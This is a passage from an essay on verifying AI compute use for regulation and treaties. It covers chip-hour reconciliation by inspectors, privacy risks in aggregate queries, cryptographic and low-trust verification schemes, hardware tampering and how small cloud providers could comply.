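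The inspector must trust the provider not to hide accounts, but can check by comparing the chip-hours it reports with the total it had available. A provider with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the hours it invoiced, used itself and left idle add up to only 50 million, it has to explain the other 22 million. The inspector can do this check without seeing any customer's code or most customers' names.

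Totals can still reveal an individual customer's compute use. An inspector might ask for the chip-hours of all customers and then for those of all customers outside Kenya. If the provider has only one Kenyan customer, subtracting the second total from the first gives that customer's chip-hours. Providers should therefore log every question and refuse totals for very small groups unless the inspector has grounds to identify a customer.

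Auditors can also use cryptography to get answers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request calculations on the data or the model without seeing either. For a question about chip-hours, sending an inspector with a laptop would cost much less than using such a system.

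Rival governments would need a stricter system. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The inspecting country would receive hashes of network traffic and later pick some at random. Isolated computers would examine the matching records and release only an answer in an agreed format. Guards and sensors would watch for hidden connections. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

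*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One verification scheme would need special-purpose devices in data centers and a separate facility that both sides had checked.

Cankaya also expects that knowing a model's total training compute would not be enough to catch a government secretly breaking a treaty. That seems right, because a whole country might help hide the work. Checking compliance with a domestic rule is easier, because a cloud company that falsifies its bills also has to deceive its accountants, its tax authority and usually its shareholders.

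### False figures, broken hardware and small providers

Cryptography guarantees that the calculation is correct, but not the figures a provider enters. If a provider enters 5 instead of 25, the four-way match will give a wrong answer. Comparing invoices with the number of chips would catch large errors. Random checks with serious penalties would deter many smaller ones, because a company that needs to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time. These checks do much less against a customer who lies about its owners, since the provider's figures would be accurate and only the name would be wrong.

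Hardware flaws are harder to deal with. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat the features that sign its statements, though most such attacks damage the chip in ways inspectors could find afterward. A flaw introduced at the factory is worse, because the owner can't repair it with a software update. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on any single chip by splitting the light in the fiber-optic cable, so that each side can use its own equipment to check what the other side's devices send. An ordinary regulator can more cheaply compare the chips' statements with bills and power use, and investigate when they don't match. Some mismatches will be innocent. Cankaya's draft mentions that a cosmic ray can flip a bit and make a hash fail, so a regulator should ask about a failed check before imposing a fine.

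Small companies could not afford most of these systems, and most wouldn't need them. A run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 8,000 H100s, so a provider with 2,000 chips can't host one. But if the rule exempted every such provider, a developer could spread a run across a dozen of them. Small providers could instead file a short statement of how many chips they own and whether any customer rents most of them. A consortium like the one in the 2024 draft cloud rule could give medium-sized companies shared software for the matching.

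The best argument for giving officials the actual records is that they could notice things nobody had thought to search for. A search for matching parent companies finds only those matches, while an investigator browsing the payment records might notice that four unrelated startups had the same accountant. Leaving the originals with providers partly addresses this, because officials can still send a new question or get a legal order for particular files. They would lose some time, and they would depend on the provider to have kept the files. They would also miss some patterns that can be found only by looking through everyone's records, and I don't see a technical way around that.

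If officials suspect the provider itself, they shouldn't rely on its answers. They would need a warrant to seize its records before anyone could change them.
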